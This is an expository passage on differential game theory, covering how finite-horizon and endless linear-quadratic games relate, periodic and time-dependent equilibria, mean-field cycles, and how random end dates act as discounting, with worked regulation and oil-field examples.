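Let q₁ = 1.5, q₂ = 0.5 and the terminal weights be zero. As the time left grows, the sum of the gains approaches 2.41, but their difference is 13.4 with one unit of time left and 745 with two. Player 1 pushes the state towards zero with very large force, and player 2 pushes it away with almost the same force. Every game of finite length has a solution, but the players' rules do not converge as the game gets longer. The algebraic equations still have a solution, with a difference of −0.25, but the solutions of games without terminal costs do not approach it as the games get longer.

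If the state neither grows nor shrinks by itself, the term 4D disappears, and the algebraic equations have no solution when q₁ and q₂ differ and infinitely many when they are equal. With several state variables, the difference can also oscillate forever as the horizon grows. Papavassilopoulos and Olsder add that in such games the algebraic equations are only a necessary condition for an equilibrium.

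The gains can also converge to a pair of rules that is not an equilibrium. Mageirou (1976), in *Values and strategies for infinite time linear quadratic games*, showed this for zero-sum games, in which one player pays the other. The algebraic Riccati equation gives the right value, but equilibrium strategies need not exist. A small game illustrates the problem. Let

ẋ = −1.25x − u + v,

and let player 1, who chooses u, pay player 2, who chooses v, the total ∫(1.5x² + u² − ½v²) dt. In the game with an end date and no terminal payment, the rules are u = p(τ)x and v = 2p(τ)x. The amount paid is p(τ)x², where p′ = 1.5 − 2.5p + p² and p(0) = 0. As the horizon grows, p approaches 1, so the rules approach u = x and v = 2x.

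In the endless game, player 1 has a much better reply to v = 2x than u = x. If player 1 does nothing, the state grows at the rate 0.75 and the running payment is 1.5x² − 2x² = −0.5x², so player 2 pays player 1 an amount that grows without limit. In a finite game this reply fails, because player 2's feedback gain falls towards zero as the end approaches, and player 2 then collects nearly 1.5x² from a state that has become large. The constant rule v = 2x would be safe only if player 1 owed x(T)² at some final date T, and the endless game has no final date.

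The value x₀² is nevertheless correct. Player 1 can keep the payoff at or below this by using u = x. Player 2 can follow the rule of a long finite game and then stop, which guarantees at least 0.998x₀² if that game has length 10. In general, Mageirou uses solutions of the differential Riccati equation to construct strategies as close to optimal as desired. Here the time-dependent rules are useful in an infinite game even though their stationary limit is not.

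### The backward recursion in separate periods

In discrete time, the players calculate the last period's rules from the terminal costs, then work backwards one period at a time to the start. Each step applies a function f that turns next period's cost matrices into this period's. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, treat this recursion as a dynamical system running backwards in time. They prove that its fixed points, the matrices that f leaves unchanged, correspond exactly to the stationary linear equilibria of the infinite-horizon game that bring the state to zero. The result holds for any number of players and state variables, provided that every player bears a cost whenever the state is not zero.

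Without this last condition, a fixed point may not be an equilibrium. The earlier variant of the regulation example in which player 1 does not care about the state is a continuous-time example of this. Solving backwards from zero terminal weights avoids the false solution in that game, because player 1's gain starts at zero and stays there, while player 2's approaches 4.236.

The fixed-point result implies that every stationary equilibrium is also the equilibrium of a finite-horizon game, with a constant rule, if the terminal cost matrices equal the stationary ones. This does not help find the equilibrium, because choosing those terminal costs requires already knowing it.

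Whether other terminal costs lead to a given fixed point depends on that point's stability. Salizzoni and colleagues tried a million combinations of terminal costs in a game with one state and two players, where the state would grow fivefold each period without control. The game has three equilibria, and the recursion always converged to one of the same two. The third is a saddle point, like the symmetric equilibrium in the regulation example, so only exceptional terminal costs lead to it.

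In their random games, the recursion always converged with one state variable and converged less often with more. Some runs ended in a repeating cycle, which the next section takes up, and in others the gains stayed bounded but never settled. In one game with three players and two states, the gains were still oscillating in a game of 1,000 periods, although a different numerical method found a stationary equilibrium. Either every equilibrium of that game repels the recursion, or the terminal costs were too far from one that attracts it. This evidence comes from simulations, and long transitions can look like permanent fluctuations. Still, it means that a long finite game is not a dependable substitute for an endless game with several states. The substitution is dependable for a single decision-maker because the finite solutions converge to the same rule from any terminal cost.

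### Using finite-horizon rules in an endless game

Engineers often solve an infinite-horizon control problem by planning only T units of time ahead at every moment and carrying out the first action of each plan. If players do this in a game, the time to go is always T, so each player's gain stays at h(T). The time-dependent rule for the finite game thus becomes a stationary rule for the infinite-horizon game.

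If the horizon is too short, the players may fail to stabilize the state. In the regulation example, players who look 0.5 units ahead always use the gain 0.95. Their efforts add up to less than 2x, so the state grows and their costs are infinite. With a horizon of 1, the gain is 1.49, the state goes to zero, and each player's cost from x = 1 is 0.824, compared with 0.774 in the symmetric equilibrium. With a horizon of 2, the difference is about 0.03%.

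Huang and colleagues analyse this method for discrete-time games in which each player chooses their own horizon. Each player calculates the equilibrium of a game of that length without terminal costs, then takes only their own first action. If the backward recursion converges to a stabilising solution, the resulting rules stabilise the system when the shortest horizon is long enough, and the players' costs approach those of the limiting equilibrium. Under the restrictive conditions mentioned earlier, the method works for any horizons, and the bound on the cost difference shrinks geometrically as the shortest one grows. The players can therefore calculate before the game how far ahead they need to look.

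In the regulation example, the player with the longer horizon makes more effort and incurs a higher cost, because the other player's smaller effort leaves more to do. If player 1 looks 1 unit ahead and player 2 looks 2 units ahead, their costs from x = 1 are 0.775 and 0.820.

A suitable terminal cost removes the need for a long horizon. Benenati and Grammatico (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, take the terminal costs from the equilibrium of the endless game and use its equilibrium rules to predict the rivals' behaviour. If the state and the actions have no limits, the repeated short game then reproduces that equilibrium exactly. As with the constant rules above, this works only if the players already know the equilibrium.

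Many practical schemes solve a simpler short game, in which players choose open-loop plans instead of feedback rules. Such plans make it easier to include constraints on forces or positions. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at applications such as driving assistance, where a person and a machine both act on the steering wheel and the machine must respond quickly. Because the players keep replanning from the current state, they still end up with a constant gain, but it generally differs from the feedback equilibrium gain. In the regulation example, long horizons give a gain of 2.22 instead of 1.55, because each player plans as if the rival would not react to changes in the state. Varga and colleagues choose the horizon and the terminal costs to reduce this mismatch, and for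 games without constraints they derive an upper bound on how far the path can deviate from the equilibrium path.

Another approach is to correct the players' calculated actions directly. The filter in Tatarenko and Bemporad's *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (2026) changes them only as much as needed to make a quadratic measure of the distance from the target fall by a prescribed amount in each period. For a class of games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and limits on the players' joint actions, this always brings the state to its target. The corrected actions are no longer an exact equilibrium, but a player's possible gain from deviating shrinks exponentially as the state approaches the target.

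### Players with different end dates

The players in one game can also have different end dates. Suppose player 1 in the regulation example leaves at date T, while player 2 must regulate the state forever. After T, player 2 regulates alone with the constant gain 4.236. Before T, both gains follow the differential Riccati equations, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 4.236 at τ = 0. As time runs backward from T, h₁ approaches 0.268 and h₂ approaches 3.732. If T is far enough away, player 2 exerts nearly all the control from the start, at a high cost, because player 1 will eventually leave.

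The solution combines an algebraic equation for the time after T with differential equations for the time before it. Jungers, Papavassilopoulos and Abou-Kandil (2012), in *Feedback Nash Strategy for games with player-dependent time horizons*, find such a mixture in discrete-time linear-quadratic games, give sufficient conditions for an equilibrium and propose an iterative algorithm to compute it. Papavassilopoulos, Abou-Kandil and Jungers (2013), in *A Nash game with long-term and short-term players*, study a single long-term player facing many players who each stay for a short time. The long-term player follows an open-loop plan, as a government does when it announces its regulations in advance and keeps to them, while the short-term players can react to the state.

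### Several states and a sensitive equation

Outside linear-quadratic games, the players have to solve the HJB equations directly, working backwards from the final payoffs. Bressan shows that this problem is usually ill-posed with two or more state variables, so an arbitrarily small change in the final payoffs can greatly change the solution.

The reason is visible in the version of the regulation example in which the state is a point in the plane and each player can push it in any direction. Player i pushes in the direction −∇V_i, where the gradient ∇V_i points in the direction in which the player's cost rises fastest. Add a tiny ripple to both value functions, with its crests perpendicular to some direction ξ. Going backwards in time, the ripple only travels if ∇V₁·ξ and ∇V₂·ξ have the same sign, so that both players want to push the state the same way along ξ. If the signs differ, the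 ripple grows at the rate

(2π/ℓ) · √(−(∇V₁·ξ)(∇V₂·ξ)),

where ℓ is the distance between crests. Halving ℓ doubles the rate, so no limit on the growth holds for all ripples. If the square root is 0.1 and ℓ is 0.01, a ripple grows by a factor of about 10²⁷ in one unit of time. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some ξ with opposite signs exists. A computer that works backwards from the end would amplify its own rounding errors in this way.

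With a single state variable, the players can agree on the direction over a range of states, as the two regulators do, so the problem can be well-posed. Bressan also finds that zero-sum games are an exception, because the terms that cause the instability cancel, and that there is no such instability if the players cooperate. There are further exceptions in games with two states where one player's choice of action depends directly on the other's, but with three or more states the problem is again usually ill-posed.

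In linear-quadratic games with several states, the guess V_i = ½xᵀX_i(τ)x admits no ripples, and the resulting Riccati equations have a solution at least near the end date. But this solution depends on the costs being exactly quadratic. Bressan and Nguyen point out that a small nonlinear change in the terminal costs can change the solution greatly, unlike in their endless games with one state variable. In applied work on finite-horizon games with several states, a quadratic model may therefore not approximate a game whose costs are only nearly quadratic.

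Bressan therefore studies infinite-horizon discounted games instead. Their HJB equations have no final date from which errors could grow backwards, but he notes that they also lack a general theory.

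## Time-dependent equilibria in games that never end

An endless game has no terminal cost to fix the players' gains at a last date. In the regulation example, the differential Riccati equations can therefore be solved forward from date 0, and the only requirement is that the gains stay positive and bounded forever. The three stationary equilibria meet this requirement because their gains are constant. Infinitely many solutions with changing gains also meet it, and each is a Markov-perfect equilibrium, even though the game's dynamics and costs don't depend on the date.

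### Gains that drift

With the date t in place of the time to go, the signs in the Riccati equations flip:

ḣ₁ = h₁² + 2h₁h₂ − 4h₁ − 1,
ḣ₂ = h₂² + 2h₁h₂ − 4h₂ − 1.

Take any solution that stays positive and bounded, and let player 2 follow u₂ = h₂(t)x. For every plan of player 1, completing the square as before gives a cost up to date T of

½h₁(0)x₀² − ½h₁(T)x(T)² + ½∫(u₁ − h₁x)² dt.

If player 1 follows the rule u₁ = h₁(t)x, the integral is zero, so the cost never exceeds ½h₁(0)x₀². For any other plan with a finite total cost, x(T) goes to zero, and since h₁ is bounded, so does the middle term. Player 1's total cost is then ½h₁(0)x₀² plus a penalty for every departure from this rule. The same holds for player 2, and from any later date and state, so the two rules are a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

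Most starting gains do not give such a solution. If the gains ever add up to less than 3.097, their sum falls from then on until one of them is negative. Equal gains slightly above 1.549 grow without limit. But as long as the sum is below 4, the difference between the gains shrinks as time passes, just as it grew with the time remaining. A curve of starting gains leads from each unequal equilibrium to the one with equal gains, and the sum stays between 3.097 and 4 along it. For a small difference d, the sum on the curve is about 3.097 + 0.070d². The difference eventually shrinks like e^(−0.903t). The table follows one solution on this curve.

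| Date | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 1.56 |

At date 0, player 2 exerts almost all the control effort, and by date 6 the two players share it almost equally. A deviation of x = 1 at date 0 causes a loss of 0.19 for player 1 and 1.69 for player 2. The same deviation at date 4 causes losses of 0.74 and 0.81. From x = 1 at date 0, the state falls to 0.21 by date 1 and 0.06 by date 2, so player 2 bears most of the combined loss before the feedback gains have evened out. The later gains would matter if a shock pushed the state away from zero again.

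The unequal efforts are best replies because each player expects them to continue for a while. Player 2 works harder today because player 1 does little now and will do slightly less than player 2 at every later date. In a game with an end date, this difference would have to come from unequal terminal costs or some other difference between the players. In the endless game, the difference at each date is sustained by the expectation of a smaller one later, and there is no last date at which it would need another cause.

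The gains at date 0 can be any point on the curve. The equilibria that start from different points are time shifts of one another, and swapping the players gives a second curve. The solutions on these two curves and the three stationary pairs are the only equilibria in rules u_i = h_i(t)x with bounded gains. As time moves forward, the unequal pairs repel all nearby solutions, and the gains cannot move in a cycle, as shown below. A bounded solution that is not constant must therefore approach the equal pair, and the only ones that do lie on the two curves.

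The calculation works because the equal pair is a saddle point of the Riccati equations, as Cartigny and Michel noted. Some solutions move away from this point as the time to go increases, so they approach it as the date increases, and these solutions produce the time-dependent equilibria.

### When drifting equilibria exist

A player who regulates the state alone has no such family. That player's gain follows ḣ = h² − 4h − 1 and stays constant if it starts at 4.236. If it starts at 4.2, it reaches zero after 1.72 units of time and then becomes negative, which would mean a negative cost. If it starts above 4.236, it becomes infinite in finite time. With only one gain, all solutions that converge to 4.236 in time to go move away from it when time runs forward. A second player adds a second direction in which the gains can move, and the equal pair attracts solutions in that direction.

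The second direction helps only if there are several stationary equilibria. When a game with two players, one state and positive cost weights has a single linear equilibrium, all nearby gains move away from it as time runs forward, and there are no drifting equilibria around it. In the example, a discount rate of 2 or more removes the two unequal equilibria and with them both drifting families.

The players also cannot switch suddenly from one pair of gains to another, because in this game the gains can change only as fast as the players' remaining costs do. Suppose they plan to use the gains 3.732 and 0.268 until date 10 and then switch to 1.549 each. Just before date 10, player 1's remaining cost is almost exactly ½ · 1.549x², because hardly any time is left before the switch. Player 1's best gain equals the coefficient of ½x² in this cost, so it must also be close to 1.549. Working backwards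 from date 10 shows that both gains are 1.549 at every earlier date.

### Cycles in continuous time

In the regulation example, the gains cannot return to where they started. As the time to go increases, the area of a small patch of pairs (h₁, h₂) shrinks at the rate 4(h₁ + h₂) − 8, which is at least 4.39 wherever the gains add up to 3.097 or more. If the gains moved around a closed loop, the pairs inside it would stay inside and the enclosed area would not change. Since the area must shrink, no such loop exists. Cartigny and Michel use the same test, known as Bendixson's criterion, for players whose control costs differ.

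The test works only in the plane, and with two state variables there are more gains than that. A variant of the regulation example then has periodic equilibria. Let the state be a point in the plane with

ẋ = 2x + πJx − u₁ − u₂,

where Jx is the vector x turned by a quarter circle. Each player minimises ½∫(|x|² + |u_i|²) dt. Without control, the state spirals outwards and makes half a turn per unit of time.

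In coordinates that rotate with the state, this rotation disappears. Since rotation does not change lengths, the game becomes two independent copies of the earlier regulation example, one for each axis. In one equilibrium of the two copies, player 1 uses the gain 3.732 along the first axis and 0.268 along the second, while player 2 does the reverse. Every deviation has the same cost in both coordinate systems, so these rules are also an equilibrium of the original game.

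In fixed coordinates, however, the two axes rotate, and the rules repeat once per unit of time. At date 0, the state (1, 0) lies on the axis where player 1 works hard, and player 1's cost from that state is 1.866. At date 0.5, the same state lies on the other axis, and player 1's cost is only 0.134. The equilibrium rules are therefore periodic, even though the dynamics and the costs do not depend on the date. Along any single path, the state rotates with the axes, so the player who does most of the work at the start continues to do so.

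This game also has stationary equilibria, such as the one in which both players use the gain 1.549 in every direction, so they can use periodic rules in equilibrium but don't have to.

### Cycles in the backward recursion

For games in separate periods, Salizzoni and colleagues found periodic equilibria by studying the backward recursion f, which turns next period's cost matrices into this period's. A cycle of length L is a list of cost matrices P₁, …, P_L with

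P₁ = f(P₂), P₂ = f(P₃), …, P_L = f(P₁).

"Stationary and time-dependent Markov equilibria in autonomous differential games" proves that using the rules in a cycle in turn forever is a Nash equilibrium of the endless game. The proof assumes that every player bears a cost whenever the state is not zero, and that some combination of rules can bring the state to zero.

The cost matrices at the start of a cycle must equal the costs of one full round plus the costs that remain after it. Since each round costs something, the state must shrink from round to round in the long run, and it goes to zero. Each player faces rivals whose gains repeat every L periods, and so solves a one-player control problem with periodic dynamics. This problem is known to have exactly one periodic solution, which is the player's own matrices in the cycle.

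Individual steps of the cycle can still push the state away from zero. In a randomly generated game with three state variables and four players, the recursion settled on a cycle of length 5. At one of the five steps, the matrix that carries the state to the next period had a spectral radius of 3.2, so the state would eventually grow about 3.2-fold per period if the players repeated that step's rules forever. This is a danger for players who replan a finite game in every period and carry out its first action, because if their planning horizon makes the recursion stop at that step, they apply those rules in every period.

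To find out how common cycles are, Salizzoni and colleagues drew the dynamics, costs and terminal costs at random for various numbers of players and state variables, and ran the recursion. They report 10,000 games per combination in one place and 100,000 in another. Some runs reached a stationary equilibrium and others never settled, but convergence to a cycle was "relatively common". They also collected 1,000 games with cycles for each of several combinations of players and states. Longer cycles were rarer, and the distribution of lengths hardly depended on the size of the game.

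They caution that these runs do not prove that periodic equilibria exist, because a recursion that drifts very slowly can look periodic for a long time. A proof would require solving the cycle equations exactly. The rotation from the previous subsection provides such a proof for specially built games. It assigns a copy of a one-state game with several stationary equilibria to each axis of the plane and turns the state by 36 degrees at the end of every period. The players use different equilibria along the two axes. After five periods the axes have turned by 180 degrees and coincide with the original ones, so the rules form a cycle of length 5. The cycles in the random games need not arise in the same way.

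The runs that never settled may point to equilibria whose rules neither converge nor repeat. If the cost matrices stay bounded forever and f is continuous on the region where they move, that region contains at least one sequence that satisfies the recursion at every date from 0 onwards. The rules of such a sequence are an equilibrium of the endless game, by the same argument as for the drifting gains. A recursion that never settles would therefore imply equilibria of this irregular kind, but the simulations cannot establish this because they stop after a finite number of periods.

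### Cycles in very large populations

Mean-field games replace the few players with a continuum of players, none of whom affects the others individually. Each player steers their own position, and the cost of a position depends on how the whole population is distributed. A player needs to know this distribution to predict future costs, so the state of the game includes it as well as the player's own position.

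"Stationary" therefore has a stricter meaning here. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Discounted Infinite Horizon and Invariant Mean Field Games*, Carmona, Tangpi and Zhang (2024) look for an invariant equilibrium, in which players follow a rule that does not depend on the date and the population's distribution never changes. They treat the starting distribution as part of the solution.

Cirant and Nurbekyan (2018), in *The variational structure and time-periodic solutions for mean-field games systems*, prove that the distribution of players can also move in a cycle. In the one-dimensional case, players move around a ring of length 1 with some random noise. Each minimises the long-run average of ½(speed)² + f(m), where m is the density of players at their position. The function f is decreasing, so players prefer crowded places. An evenly spread population, with m = 1 everywhere, is a stationary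 equilibrium.

Now add a small wave to the even distribution, with one crest around the ring. To first order, the height a of the wave satisfies

ä = λ(λ + f′(1))a, with λ = 4π² ≈ 39.5.

If players care little about crowds, the factor λ + f′(1) is positive, and the equation has only solutions that grow or shrink exponentially. None of these except a = 0 stays bounded in both the past and the future. If f′(1) is below −39.5, the factor is negative, and the equation is that of a spring, so the crowd gathers, disperses and gathers again. Cirant and Nurbekyan require f′(1) to lie between −8π² and −4π², so that shorter waves do not oscillate as well. They then find periodic equilibria close to the even distribution, with periods close to

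1/√(−4π² − f′(1)).

For f′(1) = −50, this is about 0.31. They also show that the solutions vary over time, but can say little else about the solutions' shape. Cirant (2017), in *On the existence of oscillating solutions in non-monotone Mean-Field Games*, had found oscillating equilibria of games with an end date. His method did not extend to games without one because the oscillations there come in pairs. The 2018 paper avoids this difficulty by writing the equilibria as the critical points of a single function.

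In these cycles, each player's action depends on their own position and the date. But if each distribution occurs only once per period, players could use the distribution instead of the date and behave in exactly the same way. The state then cycles under a rule that need not use the date. In the rotating regulation game, by contrast, players act differently in the same state on different dates.

Travelling waves are another kind of cycle, in which a crowd moves around a ring at constant speed. *Topological bifurcations in a mean-field game* (2024) cites a proof that such a wave can coexist with a steady equilibrium in an endless game. *Phase transition in a kinetic mean-field game model of inertial self-propelled agents* (2024) found waves numerically when the cost of control was slightly below a critical value. Above that value, its algorithm always ended at one of two steady equilibria.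 *The tragedy of the commons* (2023) proves that periodic travelling waves exist at every sufficiently low speed in a game about a shared resource. An observer moving with a travelling wave sees a steady distribution, just as an observer turning with the axes sees constant gains in the regulation game.

Discounting can rule out cycles altogether. Höfer (2026), in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods*, studies games in which all players' crowding costs derive from one common function of the distribution. He constructs a quantity ℒ that changes at the rate

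dℒ/dt = −ρQ,

where ρ is the discount rate and Q is the mean squared speed at which the population's mass flows. In a periodic equilibrium, ℒ must return to its starting value after each period. Since it can never rise, Q must be zero throughout, and the distribution does not move at all. With ρ = 0, ℒ would be constant and would not prevent oscillations, much as a pendulum can swing forever without friction. Höfer's result and the cycles of Cirant and Nurbekyan are consistent for this reason, although they do not cover exactly the same costs. Cirant and Nurbekyan let the cost depend on the density at a single point, while Höfer needs it to vary smoothly with the whole distribution.

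Höfer also proves that if there is only one stationary equilibrium, every time-dependent equilibrium converges to it. He applies this to a model of players who want to synchronise with one another, and shows that the population always ends up evenly spread if this wish is weaker than a critical strength. If there are several stationary equilibria, the theorem allows the distribution to keep moving from one towards another, ever more slowly. Cirant and De Bernardi (2025), in *The local turnpike property in Mean Field Control and Games with quadratic Hamiltonian*, give a condition on a single stationary equilibrium under which solutions close to it approach it exponentially fast. The condition applies with or without discounting, even if there are other stationary equilibria.

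### Games that need time-dependent rules

All the games so far also have stationary equilibria. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*, gave an example of a game that has none. In each period, three players simultaneously choose whether to continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 3, 0) if player 1 quits alone, (0, 1, 3) if player 2 does, and (3, 0, 1) if player 3 does. Nobody receives more than 1 if several quit together, and there is no discounting. In equilibrium, the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability ½ in the first period, player 2 in the second, and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats.

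This is a stochastic game in separate periods, but its logic carries over to a differential game. Suppose three towns can clear a stock x of waste, with

ẋ = −(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)x,

where each clearing rate u_i lies between 0 and 1. Each tonne that town 1 clears is worth 1 to town 1, 3 to town 2 and nothing to town 3. Town 2's clearing benefits town 2 and town 3 in the same way, and town 3's benefits town 3 and town 1. The game never ends, and nobody discounts.

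Suppose the towns follow stationary rules u_i(x). The stock must keep falling, because if it stopped, any town could gain by clearing some more. It therefore passes each level exactly once, and what a town earns there per tonne is an average of 1, 3 and 0, weighted by the clearing rates. A town clears at a given level only if the other towns' clearing alone would give it no more than 1 per tonne. There are four cases:

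- If all three towns clear, this condition requires u₂ ≥ 2u₃ for town 1, u₃ ≥ 2u₁ for town 2 and u₁ ≥ 2u₂ for town 3. Together they imply u₂ ≥ 8u₂, which is impossible for a positive rate.
- If exactly two towns clear, one of them earns 3 on every tonne the other clears, so it would rather stop.
- If one town clears alone, one of the others earns nothing and would rather join in.
- If nobody clears, the stock stops falling.

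So no stationary rules are an equilibrium, even though they may depend on the stock in any way.

The towns do have an equilibrium in rules that depend on the date. Town 1 clears at the full rate for ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time, which halves the stock. Town 2 then does the same, then town 3, and the cycle repeats. At the start of town 1's turn, each remaining tonne is worth 1 to town 1, 2 to town 2 and 1 to town 3. At the end of the turn, these values are 1, 1 and 2. A remaining tonne is never worth less than 1 to any town, and a town gets exactly 1 by clearing it, so no town gains by clearing out of turn. During its own turn, a town is indifferent between clearing and waiting, so it is willing to clear. This reasoning holds at every date and for every stock, so the equilibrium is Markov-perfect.

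The absence of discounting is essential. If the towns discount at a rate r of at most 1, they have a stationary equilibrium in which each clears at the constant rate u_i = r. A remaining tonne is then worth 1 to every town, so each is indifferent about how fast it clears. As r approaches zero, the towns clear more slowly, and a tonne remains for 1/(3r) units of time on average. In the limit they do nothing, which is not an equilibrium.

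In discrete time, discounted games with finitely many states and actions always have a stationary equilibrium, but those with a continuum of states may not. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, constructs a counterexample for every discount factor. Part of the state is an infinite sequence of 1s and −1s. In each period, one player chooses between L and R, and the first number of the sequence then drops out. The player wants to match the next player's action if that number is 1 and to choose the opposite action if it is −1.

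Levy shows that in a stationary equilibrium, the player would choose one of the actions almost with certainty in almost every state. Changing any single number in the sequence would then reverse the choice, so half of all sequences would have to lead to L, and changing two numbers would leave the choice the same. But the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, a result in probability theory, implies that a rule unaffected by changing two numbers leads to L for either almost all sequences or almost none. The only exceptions are rules so irregular that one cannot compute expected payoffs from them, and Levy's definition of a strategy excludes such rules.

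By a similar argument, Levy proves that this game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state and the date. Equilibria do exist in strategies that depend on the history of play.

Levy's paper contains another example, in which chance spreads the next state smoothly over a range. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, explain that its proof was wrong because it left out some equilibria of a small game used in the construction, and they replace the example. In the new game, the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each period, it either jumps to a random higher number or moves to 1, where all payoffs are zero from then on. In any stationary equilibrium, the combined size of two players' remaining payoffs would have to grow as the state rises towards 1, but no payoffs remain at 1. The proof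 needs a payoff term that varies as erratically as the path of a randomly moving particle. Levy notes in the original paper that games with smooth random transitions always have approximate stationary equilibria, in which no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating.

Neither of Levy's constructions carries over directly to differential games. The first needs different states that lead to the same next state, but two paths of a differential equation never merge if the dynamics and the rules are smooth. The corrected example needs random jumps and extremely irregular payoffs, which the differential games discussed here do not have. These examples therefore leave open whether a discounted differential game with smooth dynamics and payoffs can have a time-dependent equilibrium but no stationary one.

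## Changing discount rates and uncertain end dates

Many games may end but have no fixed end date. *Subgame consistent solution for random-horizon cooperative dynamic games* lists leases, terms of office and contracts that come up for renewal as examples. Suppose two firms pump oil from the same field under concessions that the government can withdraw at any time. Whether the firms can still base their extraction rules on the remaining oil alone depends on whether the risk of losing the concessions changes with the date.

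### A random end works like extra discounting

Let S(t) be the probability that the game is still running at date t, and suppose the players cannot influence it. A player receives the running payoff at date t only if the game has lasted that long, so the expected total is

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) S(t) L_i dt.

The risk of ending is the rate λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) at which a game that is still running stops at date t. Solving for S gives S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds), so the weight on date t is

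e^(−rt) S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (r + λ(s)) ds).

Suppose a game still running at time t ends within the next short interval dt with probability λ(t) dt. Players who discount at the rate r then behave as they would in an endless game with the discount rate r + λ(t). If player i receives a final payoff B_i(x) when the game ends, its expected value over the interval is λ(t)B_i(x) dt, so the term λ(t)B_i(x) is added to the player's running payoff.

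If the risk of ending, λ, is constant, a concession that has lasted 30 years is as likely to last another ten as a new one is to last ten. The clock-resetting argument then applies with r + λ in place of r, so infinite-horizon models cover some games that will certainly end. These games have no latest possible end date to work back from, so interpreting an infinite horizon this way gives no reason to prefer the equilibrium that Cartigny and Michel select.

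The risk may also depend on the state, for example if the government withdraws concessions more often when little oil is left. The left side of the HJB equation is then (r + λ(x))V, which still does not depend explicitly on time. Random changes other than the end of the game raise no new difficulty if their probabilities stay constant. *Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Differential Games with Branching Payoffs* (Yeung, 2001) characterises a Nash equilibrium for autonomous games whose payoffs can branch at random, with an application to renewable resources.

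Constant discounting preserves stationarity only if players evaluate payoffs by their expected sum. A risk-sensitive player might instead minimise the expected value of exp(θ∫e^(−rt)L dt), where θ measures risk aversion. At date s, all remaining costs carry the factor e^(−rs) inside the exponential, so the player acts as if risk aversion were only θe^(−rs). Because this value falls over time, the player generally needs a rule that depends on the date. *Nonzero-sum risk-sensitive stochastic differential games* (Ghosh, 2016) proves that equilibria exist in Markov rules for discounted costs and in stationary rules for long-run average costs, under different conditions in each case.

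### A risk that changes with the date

If λ depends on the date, the HJB equation becomes

(r + λ(t))V_i − ∂V_i/∂t = max over u_i of { L_i + (∂V_i/∂x)·f }.

If neither the rivals' rules nor V_i depended on the date, the right side would stay constant while the left side changed with λ(t). That is possible only in states where V_i is zero, so the value must depend on the date, and the best actions usually do too.

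The oil field shows by how much. Let the stock x fall at the rate u₁ + u₂, and let each firm receive ln u_i per unit of time. The guess V_i = H(t)·ln x + g(t) solves the HJB equation with u_i = x/H(t), where

H(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ exp(−∫ₜˢ (r + λ(z)) dz) ds

is the total weight of the future as seen from date t. Let r be 0.05 per year, and suppose the government cannot withdraw the concessions for the first ten years, after which the risk is 0.15 per year. From year 10 on, each firm pumps 20% of the remaining oil per year. It already pumps 9.2% per year at the start and 12% in year 5, compared with 5% if the concessions were permanent. Neither the field nor the running payoffs have changed, but the same stock leads to different actions in different years.

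### Rescaling the state in the regulation example

In linear-quadratic games, a change of variables turns discounting into slower growth. Let the state in the regulation example grow slightly faster than before,

ẋ = 2.05x − u₁ − u₂,

and let player i minimise ½∫D(t)(x² + u_i²) dt, where the weight D(t) starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate δ(t). Define X = √D·x and U_i = √D·u_i. The cost is then ½∫(X² + U_i²) dt, without discounting, and since √D shrinks at the rate δ/2,

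Ẋ = (2.05 − δ(t)/2)X − U₁ − U₂.

Cartigny and Michel use this substitution for a constant discount rate, and it works the same way for a changing one. It leaves the gains unchanged because U_i/X equals u_i/x.

Now let δ be 0.1 until date 10 and 0.6 afterwards. This could describe players who always discount at 0.1 and, from date 10 on, also face a risk of 0.5 per unit of time that the game ends. The effective growth rate is 2 before date 10, as in the original example, and 1.75 afterwards. From date 10 on, the symmetric stationary gain is 1.404, the positive solution of 3h² − 3.5h − 1 = 0. The earlier gains come from solving the differential Riccati equations backward from date 10, with 1.404 as the terminal weight.

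| Date | Gain of each player |
|---|---|
| 8 or earlier | 1.549 |
| 9 | 1.548 |
| 9.5 | 1.537 |
| 9.9 | 1.460 |
| 10 or later | 1.404 |

The players reduce their effort slightly before date 10, while the discount rate is still 0.1, because they know that any deviation left at date 10 will lower their payoffs by less. If the change took them by surprise, the gain would stay at 1.549 until date 10 and then jump down. Because of their lower effort, the state's decay rate falls from 1.047 per unit of time long before date 10 to 0.758 after it.

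The other equilibria also carry over. After date 10, one player could use the gain 3.186 and the other 0.314. Players who expect this use gains close to 3.732 and 0.268 long before date 10. But if the discount rate rises above 2.1 at date 10, the effective growth rate falls below 1, and equal gains are the only equilibrium in linear rules with bounded gains from then on. Identical players must then also use equal gains before date 10. An expected rise in the risk that the game ends can therefore select one of the three equilibria, although a slight difference between the players would again lead to a gap between their gains that is larger at earlier dates.

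### Players who discount at different rates

If the two players have different discount rates, no single rescaling removes both. Each player's Riccati equation simply contains that player's own effective growth rate, 2.05 − δ_i/2. With δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.6, the equations are

h₁² + 2h₁h₂ − 4h₁ − 1 = 0,
h₂² + 2h₁h₂ − 3.5h₂ − 1 = 0.

The equations for the gains contain no date, and they again have three positive solutions. In one, player 1 uses the gain 1 and player 2 uses 2, so player 2, who is less patient, works harder, but only because player 1 does little. In the other two, the gains of players 1 and 2 are 3.80 and 0.23, or 0.41 and 3.01. The equilibria of long finite games without terminal costs approach the solution with 3.80 and 0.23, in which the patient player does nearly all the work.

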